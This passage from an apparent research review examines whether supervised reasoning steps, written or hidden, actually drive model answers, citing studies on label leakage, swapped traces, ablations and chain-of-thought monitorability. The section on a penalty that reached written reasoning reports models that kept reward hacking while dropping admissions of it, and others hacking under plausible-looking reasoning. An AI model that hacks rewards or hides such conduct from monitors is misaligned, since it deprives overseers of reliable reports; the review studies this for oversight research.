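*I* and *H* are again mutual information and entropy, *ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score for concept *i*, and *c*ᵢ is its true value. Models with incomplete label sets leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not remove it.

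These problems may not show up in a model's accuracy. In one comparison, two models that differed only in λ were both 100% accurate on concepts and answers. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the models' concept scores with the true concept values, the model with the higher λ stayed at 100%. The other model's accuracy fell by 67 points because its *f* had come to depend on information that the true values don't contain.

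Concept embedding models have more room for leakage because they represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, which also makes them closer to the hidden steps of language models. In ordinary bottleneck models, stronger concept supervision reduces the information that concept scores carry about other concepts. In embedding models, it increased that information along with the information about the right concept. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which these models identified birds about as well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

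*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the same leakage measure to four architectures, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and another model with richer concept representations 0.108. The fourth model scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

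A simpler test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information in the concept layer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) used this test and a related one. A model that works without human concept labels leaked strongly, while the paper's own model, which represents the dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. Both tests used a complete set of labels, so the models had less to gain from leakage than they would with an incomplete set.

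### Whether leakage is harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is worth having, because real label sets are nearly always incomplete and a model that relies only on them will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the strict bottleneck's.

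Some leaky models stop responding to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses this with an extra loss that replaces all the concept scores with their labels during training and penalizes wrong answers. With this loss, the large model improved when a user corrected its concepts. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most influential units were the same as in the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the loss. But the loss relies on the concept labels being true, so false labels would teach the model to respond to corrections in the wrong way.

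Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the unlabeled part holds what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information stays in its own unit. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions. This happens because *f* learned from particular combinations of concept scores and unlabeled values, and a correction changes a concept score without changing the unlabeled values.

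Such extreme cases may be rare, but Verghese and colleagues also found harmful corrections in trained models, especially when the concept list was incomplete. The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends reduced the harm from correcting every concept at once, but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. Adding a penalty for each correction that made the answer worse made these failures much rarer and smaller.

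### From images to language models

Park and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to language models with concept layers, because those models also predict concepts before answers. They did not test this, and there are two reasons to expect different results with reasoning steps. They flipped labels at random, whereas the errors in step labels from rollouts or lenient judges are systematic. Their image models also use a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts, while a reasoning step can be worded correctly in many ways and appear at different points in the sequence.

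The arithmetic for rare labels still applies. If 4% of the steps in a dataset are wrong and 10% of the labels flip at random, more than 70% of the steps labeled "wrong" are correct.

Experiments on language models have so far given indirect evidence. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a process reward model on whole-solution labels and introduced one-sided label errors by replacing some of the correct solutions with flawed ones that were still labeled correct. F1 on ProcessBench tended to fall as the share of mislabeled solutions grew, although the paper describes the method as robust.

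Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with wrong final answers as labels. The training compares several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that match the label. If the model never produces the wrong answer, all its attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If some attempts do produce it, training reinforces the mistake.

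Even harmless-looking wrong labels reduced accuracy. As their share rose from 10% to 50%, the average across six mathematics benchmarks fell from 44.5% to 36.1%. Early in training, though, the model improved about as fast on mislabeled problems as on the others, probably because what it learned from correct labels carried over. Yang and colleagues used this early improvement to correct suspect labels, replacing them with the model's most common answer once that answer had become steadily more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this brought accuracy back to 44.9%.

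Both papers judge the effect of wrong labels by the model's outputs. A brief search found no experiments that vary the share of wrong step labels in a language model's training and then inspect its hidden states, but the search was too limited to rule them out. The closest comparison is probably the jointly trained bottleneck, since most hidden-step methods also train the steps and the answer together and use large vectors that leave plenty of room for leakage. If hidden-step models behave the same way, then as random errors in the step labels increased, the hidden steps would become harder to decode long before the answers got much worse. Testing this would take models trained on the same problems with different amounts of random and one-sided error, a probe for the true steps in each model, and interventions to check whether the answer still depends on those steps.

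## Whether written steps that match their labels produce the answer

A model that writes out the labeled steps may still reach its answer another way. To test this, researchers train two copies of a model on the same problems and correct answers. They give one copy correct traces and the other traces that are wrong or belong to different problems. For the book problem, the second copy might learn to write 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 / 4 = 21, followed by the correct answer, 60. If the model needs the content of the steps to get the answer, the second copy should do much worse. A third copy, trained on answers alone, shows whether traces help at all.

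Wrong traces could still help in two ways. Every token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, so it could work on the problem internally while writing something irrelevant. A wrong trace can also keep the usual format, and the model may learn arithmetic from practicing that format and apply it to the real problem. A model might therefore need only extra tokens, only tokens in the right format, or tokens whose meaning fits the problem.

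### Mazes with searches from other mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that gives each cell *n* the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

A cell's score is *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell five moves from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 5 + 7 = 12. A\* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and opens its free neighbors. The trace lists every cell that A\* opens or closes, with its coordinates and its *g* and *h* values, followed by the path.

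A program can check such a trace by replaying it. The trace is invalid if it ever enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't open, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The model's path counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. One training set had 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. Another had 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, and these mazes can contain loops. For the swapped versions, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with the search trace from another maze.

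The table gives the percentage of correct paths on five kinds of test maze. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, and drunkard's-walk mazes resemble caves.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
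| Random walls, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, training on correct traces raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, and training on swapped traces, taken from unrelated mazes, raised it slightly more. The models trained on swapped traces did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although they never wrote a valid trace. The models trained on correct traces usually wrote a valid one when they found a correct path. The model trained on Wilson mazes did so 92% to 98% of the time on the three kinds of maze without loops, and the model trained on random-wall mazes did so 81% to 93% of the time across all five kinds.

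Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, they varied the share of traces that were swapped. As that share grew, accuracy fell, then rose until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. A mixture may be worse than either extreme because the model can't learn to rely on the trace or to ignore it.

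The models trained on correct traces may also do worse because they use their traces. If a model takes its path from its own search, a mistake in the search can make the path wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues report that many searches ran to the 32,000-token limit without producing a solution. A model that has learned to ignore the trace doesn't need the search to succeed. This could explain much of its advantage on unfamiliar mazes, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

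Trace validity also fell on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose searches took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths had valid traces. Longer traces offer more chances for a mistake, but at the same error rate per token, validity would have fallen only to about 78%.

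Further training on final answers didn't reliably make the traces valid. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding correct solutions. The model trained on correct traces for random-wall mazes went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on correct traces for Wilson mazes, that share stayed near 98%. Outcome supervision therefore sometimes undoes the match between steps and labels that earlier training produced.

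### Question answering with the wrong evidence

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used pretrained language models. Their traces have two parts, the type of question and the evidence that answers it. One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace contains the relation "during" and his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace contains a different relation and a different job, but it is still followed by the museum as the answer.

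The table shows accuracy in percent on three datasets. CoTemp has questions like this one about overlapping dates, MARCO has search-engine queries with web passages, and bAbI has simple reasoning puzzles.

| Model and dataset | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
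| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

Correct traces clearly helped in only one row, Qwen on MARCO, where wrong traces gave about three quarters of the gain. In the other rows, the models did about as well or better without a trace, so these tasks are a weak test of whether a model's answers depend on the meaning of its steps.

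Bhambri and colleagues also found that correct answers following wrong traces made up 25.7% of all test cases on CoTemp, 32.7% on MARCO and 71.5% on bAbI. These figures appear to be for the smaller Llama model after training on correct traces. If so, dividing them by the model's accuracy shows that about 65% of its correct answers on CoTemp, well over 90% on MARCO and about 76% on bAbI followed wrong traces.

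These shares are much higher than in the mazes, partly because the models never learned to write the traces well. Even after training on correct traces, they named the right question type only 39% to 62% of the time. Such a mistake may not prevent a correct answer. In one example, Qwen wrote "equal" instead of "during" but cited the museum job, which was all it needed to answer.

The "wrong" traces may also have been partly right. On MARCO, models trained on them cited the right evidence more often than models trained on correct traces (52.5% vs. 40.6% for Qwen, and 43.9% vs. 21.4% for Llama). Either some of the supposedly wrong evidence was useful, or the scoring accepted partial matches.

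Bhambri and colleagues also tested the models trained on wrong traces and found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers. They conclude that the two are independent, but a nonsignificant result doesn't establish independence, and a link is least likely in models that learned to write wrong traces.

### School arithmetic with checkable steps

A September 2026 study gives a clearer picture. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of word problems that records which quantities each calculation depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. How many organs does a marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division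 by 23 counts. The steps are:

- manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16
- organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 14

A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and that the arithmetic is correct. If a step should add the number of salivary glands to the 18 ilea, the program rejects a trace that adds the number of manatees instead, even though both numbers are 21.

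Puduppully and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They tested one of these models on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid traces | Share of correct answers with invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

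Most of the drop from 98.3% to 39.7% comes from wrong answers. Invalid traces account for about 18 of the 59 points.

At 23 operations, the program couldn't parse nearly half of the invalid traces that came with correct answers, and some of those may contain only a formatting error. Excluding these, about 17% of the correct answers had a trace that the program parsed but marked wrong. Most of these traces used the wrong quantity in some step, an error a reader could notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

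Some of the invalid traces probably reached the correct answer by luck. There are only 23 possible answers, and zero is a common one because multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But at 23 operations, at least 30% of the invalid traces ended in a correct answer, so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained some models on traces that belonged to other problems. For other models, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace into one unreadable block and left the later sentences intact. The table gives accuracy in percent.

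| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the problems in the training range correctly, but it did worse than the model trained without traces. The swapped-trace model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, which a model can evidently solve without written steps. At 15 operations, its accuracy was 20%, compared with 99% for the model trained on correct traces, so the meaning of the steps matters on these longer problems.

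Swapped traces may work for mazes but not for arithmetic because the tasks need different kinds of computation, though neither study tested this explanation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so to continue a calculation beyond the last one, it has to output a result and read it back in. Irrelevant tokens let it run more calculations in parallel, but they can't carry the result of one calculation into the next. Finding a path through a maze may split into parallel parts more easily than a long chain of sums and products.

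The checker is strict enough to reject every trace when the first 10% of sentences are scrambled, yet accuracy with these traces was as high as with correct ones. The scrambled block still contained the names and numbers, and the later steps were intact and could build on them. An invalid trace can therefore contain most of the information the model needs.

Labels also affect whether a trace looks planned. Earlier researchers using iGSM found that models calculated only the necessary quantities, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of the traces this model generated had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

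The original model was also less selective when the question changed. Its training questions always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When asked for an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued toward the last one. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so the model had learned some selection, but part of what looked like planning came from how the training questions were built.

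### Tokens, format and meaning

The experiments remove different things from the trace, so they test different ways the answer might depend on it. The last column compares accuracy with the altered traces to accuracy with no trace.

| Altered trace | What it keeps | What it tests | Altered vs. none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped maze searches | Tokens and format | Whether the model needs the meaning | 83% vs. 10% on Wilson mazes |
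| Wrong evidence in question answering | Tokens and format, perhaps some meaning | Whether the model needs the meaning | 20% vs. 3% for Qwen on MARCO, little or no gain elsewhere |
| Swapped arithmetic | Tokens and format | Whether the model needs the meaning | 20% vs. 25% at 15 operations |
| Fully scrambled arithmetic | Tokens, including the problem's own names and numbers | Whether tokens are enough without format | 5% vs. 25% at 15 operations |
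| Arithmetic with 30% scrambled | All tokens, with the later steps intact | Whether every step must be readable | 75% vs. 25% at 15 operations |

The maze experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of their format. Training a model with thousands of identical filler tokens in place of the search would test whether extra tokens are enough. Hao and colleagues made this kind of comparison on grade-school word problems and found that filler tokens helped only slightly.

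All these comparisons are between models with different training. If a model can learn a task from swapped traces, meaningful steps aren't necessary for learning that task. But a model trained on correct traces may still use its written steps to produce the answer. Only an intervention can show whether it does, and in Ouali and colleagues' test the answer nearly always followed the written steps they inserted.

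Most traces were valid on familiar problems. At 15 operations, 99.5% of the correct answers in the arithmetic study had valid traces, as did 97.7% of the correct paths on Wilson mazes. A trace can be informative about the answer even if validity is below 100%, so the 100% that Valmeekam and colleagues argue is needed for reliable prediction is too strict. A better measure would compare how often traces are valid when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The drop in validity on harder problems is a more serious concern, because people are most likely to rely on a trace when they can't easily check the answer.

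Most of the models are also small, and the three studies share a coauthor, Subbarao Kambhampati, so other groups should repeat the experiments. The few tests on larger models support the same conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters on mazes and got largely similar results, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost less than three points on CoTemp when its traces were wrong.

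Frontier models are far larger, and greater scale could make written steps less necessary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI expects both trends to make reasoning harder to monitor as models improve, though it calls these measures imperfect proxies.

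### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A step label can also be a penalty for writing something. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases.

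Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs of hacking are proportional to the actual number of hacks, we can combine these figures. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. At the end there were 126 hacks, and about 46 went unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. Almost two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the model's reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful for monitoring, but anyone counting only those mentions would have thought hacking was declining.

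The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The penalty in effect labeled the admission as wrong, and the model could avoid it by omitting the admission while still hacking.

Training may weaken the link between reasoning and behavior even when it does not penalize particular content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original outputs. The models learned to hack the reward while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. One explanation is that the original model would have written such reasoning, so keeping it reduced the penalty.

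Training can also strengthen the link between the written steps and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mutual information between its trace and its output. The method needs no step labels and no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained against a monitor. In models without this problem, it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. The reward depends on how well the trace predicts the output, so a trace full of false steps could still score well if the output followed from it.

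## Testing whether text models use their supervised hidden steps

Researchers test a hidden step by decoding it, removing it, adding noise to it or replacing it with a state from another run. Suppose a model trained on step labels answers the book problem with 60, and its first hidden step should hold 1200, the number of pages.

Researchers can decode a hidden step by training a probe or by using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the hidden vectors and needs no training. Neither method shows whether the model uses the decoded value.

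Removing the step tests whether the model needs it. If the answer is still 60, the step was unnecessary for this question. It may still have influenced the answer when present, because a network can compute the same result in several ways and use another when the first fails. If the answer changes, the model may have needed the 1200, or it may have failed because it never encountered such an input in training. Using noise instead of removing the step has the same problem.

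Patching copies a state from a run on one question into a run on another. If the answer changes to match the copied state, the model used something in it. The model produced the replacement vector, so it is less likely to break the model's computation. But a successful patch doesn't show what the state contains, because a state that holds "3 books" could pass the test just as well as one that holds "1200 pages".

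Researchers also have to choose what to patch. Each layer of a transformer computes keys and values from a hidden step, and later positions read them. *SCIT* (2026) varies which of these internal objects it replaces to find out which carries the computation.

### Adding noise and removing steps

Cui and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which give individual hidden states their own labels. They added heavy noise to the hidden steps after these were complete, then let the model answer. For written reasoning, they added the noise to the last token before the answer. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, in percent, on arithmetic problems from GSM8K and logic puzzles from ProsQA, where each question names two possible answers.

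| Method | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with noise | Logic | Logic with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

On arithmetic, the two methods with step labels lost most of their accuracy, while Coconut and CODI kept about half of theirs. On the logic puzzles, SIM-CoT hardly needed its hidden steps, although each had a label. Labeling each step therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

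The arithmetic pattern also depends on the base model. With GPT-2, Coconut fell from 34.1% to 3.8%, a larger relative drop than SIM-CoT's, which was from 42.2% to 7.1%.

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of the vector's 2,048 dimensions, which made it about 100 times as long as a typical hidden step. This probably explains why accuracy with written reasoning was only 0.4% on the logic puzzles. A model that had lost its reasoning and guessed between the two options would be right half the time, so the noise must have stopped the model from naming either option properly. CoLaR's 60.9% is closer to what we would expect from a model that can still answer but has lost most of the relevant information.

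Removing all the hidden steps, which avoids the noise, gave similar results. CODI with Llama still solved around 30% of the arithmetic problems. On the logic puzzles, accuracy hardly changed for any method except CoLaR, whose accuracy fell to about chance. CoLaR's accuracy on arithmetic fell nearly to zero.

CoLaR depends on its hidden steps most consistently, but they don't seem to help it much. Its arithmetic accuracy was 25.2% with Llama and 18.4% with GPT-2, while models that Chen and colleagues trained without any steps scored 33.0% and 18.7%. The comparison is rough because the training differed, and Cui and colleagues fixed CoLaR's compression at five tokens per state to match the other methods.

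### When removal is misleading

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, also removed the hidden steps from GPT-2 models. On arithmetic, Coconut's score fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On the logic puzzles, neither score changed by more than 0.2 points. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes Coconut's hidden steps as placeholders because altering them had little effect, a description that fits the logic puzzle results but not the arithmetic results.

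One Coconut variant, trained with examples from other stages mixed in 30% of the time, scored 30.8% on arithmetic with its hidden steps and 39.1% without them. The steps still influenced its answers when they were present. When Aswal and colleagues copied all the hidden steps from a run on one question into a run on another, the output moved strongly toward that of the first question.

The result can also depend on what replaces the hidden states. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all six hidden states of a Llama model trained with CODI on the logic puzzles. Replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of the answers. Noise of the same length as the original states changed 1.4%, and the average state for each position changed 0.4%. An average state contains nothing specific to the question, but it is closer than zeros to what the model normally receives.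 The zeros therefore probably changed answers mostly by disrupting the model, not by removing information it needed.

### Logic puzzles solved without the logic

A model that doesn't need its hidden steps might still reason correctly in its ordinary layers. To test this, Jin and colleagues changed one link in each of 405 logic puzzles so that the other option became correct. They then counted how often a model switched to the new answer on the puzzles it had originally solved.

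| GPT-2 trained with | Switched to the new answer |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Answers only | 0.3% |

The models with hidden steps usually kept an answer after an edit had made it incorrect, so they can't have been following the chain of links reliably. The edits themselves were not too confusing, because in a control experiment on 345 puzzles, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after edits that changed it.

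Coconut lost this ability during training. As the second and third hidden steps replaced written ones, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of switched answers fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When Jin and colleagues delayed the change to hidden steps, the decline also came later. Adding step labels at the hidden positions made the model respond better to edits in the later stages, which is direct evidence that labels can reduce the decline.

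The answer format also matters. The same researchers trained Coconut on two versions of the GSM8K problems, one with two answer options and one with none. During training, the model's answers became less sensitive to noise in the hidden steps on the two-option version and more sensitive on the open-ended one. When the question already contains the right answer, learning cues for choosing between the options may be easier for a model than carrying out the calculation.

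Cui and colleagues made Coconut depend on its hidden steps in the logic puzzles by changing two parts of its training. They kept using examples from earlier stages, and they trained the model only on the next step in those stages, so that the final answer appeared less often in training. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. Since 4.4% is far below guessing, the test shows that corrupting the hidden state now disrupted the model's answers, but not that the model used the state's content as intended.

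### Stronger supervision and fewer alternatives

Cui and colleagues tested whether step labels discourage hidden states from keeping several options open. For each arithmetic problem, they sampled 100 answers after the hidden steps and counted the distinct ones.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, with earlier stages mixed in | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
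| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces bypass but leaves less room for alternatives. The GPT-2 result for CoLaR supports this, but the rest of the table doesn't fit well. SIM-CoT gave a greater variety of answers than CODI, which has weaker supervision, with both base models, and CoLaR did too with Llama. They suggest that CODI's shortcuts lead it straight to an answer, which would reduce variety for a reason other than strong supervision.

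More alternatives also did little for accuracy. In a related test, the modified Coconut model completed one step in hidden form and wrote out the rest. At least one of 100 samples was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% for a model that wrote every step. But the most common answer was correct about 44% of the time for both models. After five hidden steps, the most common answer was correct 39.4% of the time, compared with 43.6% for written steps. The variety may partly reflect uncertainty about a single calculation rather than several lines of reasoning held at once.

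### Following one value through the hidden steps

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses arithmetic problems with known intermediate values to trace where a small CODI model stores a value and where it reads it. The model gets a list of numbers. It starts with the first, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1 \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

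For 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate value *s*₂ is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39.

The logit lens showed *s*₂ in all six hidden steps, at average probabilities of 0.36 to 0.71, and probes recovered it almost perfectly. To see where the model used it, the researchers paired questions that had the same last number but different values of *s*₂. They copied one state at a time from the second question into the first and checked whether the answer changed to the second question's. In a separate test, they let the answer position read from only one of the hidden steps or surrounding markers at a time.

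| Position | Answer follows the copied state | Accuracy when the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the hidden steps | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

The marker strongly affects the answer because the model computes the hidden steps from it, although the answer position can get almost no information from the marker directly. At step 5, *s*₂ is still easy to decode, but replacing the state there has almost no effect. The second test suggests that step 5 holds a copy of *s*₂ that the model can use in about half the cases when it has no other copy, but that it can normally rely on the earlier copies. Replacing one state at a time can therefore miss information that the model stores in several places.

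The model handled the last number, 4 in the example, differently. When the researchers changed it in the question, copying states from the original run into the hidden steps never restored the original answer, but copying the state at the answer position after the second of the model's three layers restored it every time. The model apparently computes 22 in the hidden steps and then combines it with the 4, which it reads directly from the question. This is compatible with step-by-step reasoning, since someone who had written down 22 would also look back at the question for the 4.

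Both intermediate values usually became decodable with three operations, but only the last one or two did with four to 31. The paper attributes this to the arithmetic, which can make much of the earlier history irrelevant to the result. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results. If the divisor is a prime number, multiplication never merges different values, so the model has to keep track of everything.

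Performance on long problems fits this explanation fairly well. In tests on lists of up to 32 numbers, CODI scored 67.1% with a divisor of 45 but only 8.7% with 41, which is prime. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% with both. With 41, where the problem required the full chain of steps, the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded from CODI's hidden steps.

With a divisor of 50, the researchers could still decode the last intermediate value after removing CODI's matching loss, but not after they also stopped training the network to write out the steps. In this task, learning to write out the steps seems to have done more than matching the states to make the value decodable.

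### How influence passes between steps

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests Coconut and CODI models on ordinary questions, which have no exact record of the intermediate values. Li and colleagues set one of six hidden steps to zero at a time. On GSM8K, this changed between 10% and 20% of answers in several models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed less than 10%. These figures count every changed answer, including wrong answers that became right.

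Li and colleagues tried five replacements other than zeros on a CODI model and found similar differences between steps, so the choice of zeros doesn't explain which steps matter most. Using zeros may still exaggerate how much the steps matter because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, zeros can push a model into states it would never normally reach.

They then measured how a change at step *t* affects a later step *s*. They decoded the answer from step *s* with and without the change and compared the two probability distributions:

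$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{changed at } t}\big)$$

*D*_KL is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The average covers the tokens of the correct answer and all the test questions.

In models that wrote out their steps, at least 60% of the total influence on GSM8K passed from one step to the next. In models with hidden steps, much more of it skipped over the steps in between. In Coconut, it often went directly from an early step to the last one. So even if a decoder produces "3 × 400 = 1200" from the first hidden step and "1200 / 20 = 60" from the second, the second calculation may not have used the first. The measure detects only changes in the predicted answer, so it would miss a change to an intermediate value that doesn't yet affect the answer.

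Decoding methods can also disagree about the same state. On yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues found that the model's own predictions favored one answer from the first steps, but a probe showed substantial support for both answers until the last step. An overseer using only one of these methods would conclude either that the model had decided early or that the question was still open, depending on the method.

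### Detecting reliance on a hint

An overseer may be able to detect unwanted behavior from a model's hidden steps without knowing how the model uses them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by adding a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 193". The hint was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

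The models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on arithmetic or on everyday-knowledge questions. Ferreira and colleagues trained them further to follow hints, then trained monitors to detect when the models had followed one. Some monitors were language models that read the question and the output, with or without text decoded from the hidden steps. Others were probes on the model's activations at the answer.

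The table shows each monitor's AUC for distinguishing cases of hint reliance from other cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from the paper's results on new datasets and the drops it reports from the original datasets, so they may be off by 0.01 due to rounding.

| Task and model | Visible output | Plus logit-lens text | Plus SIM-CoT decoder text | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
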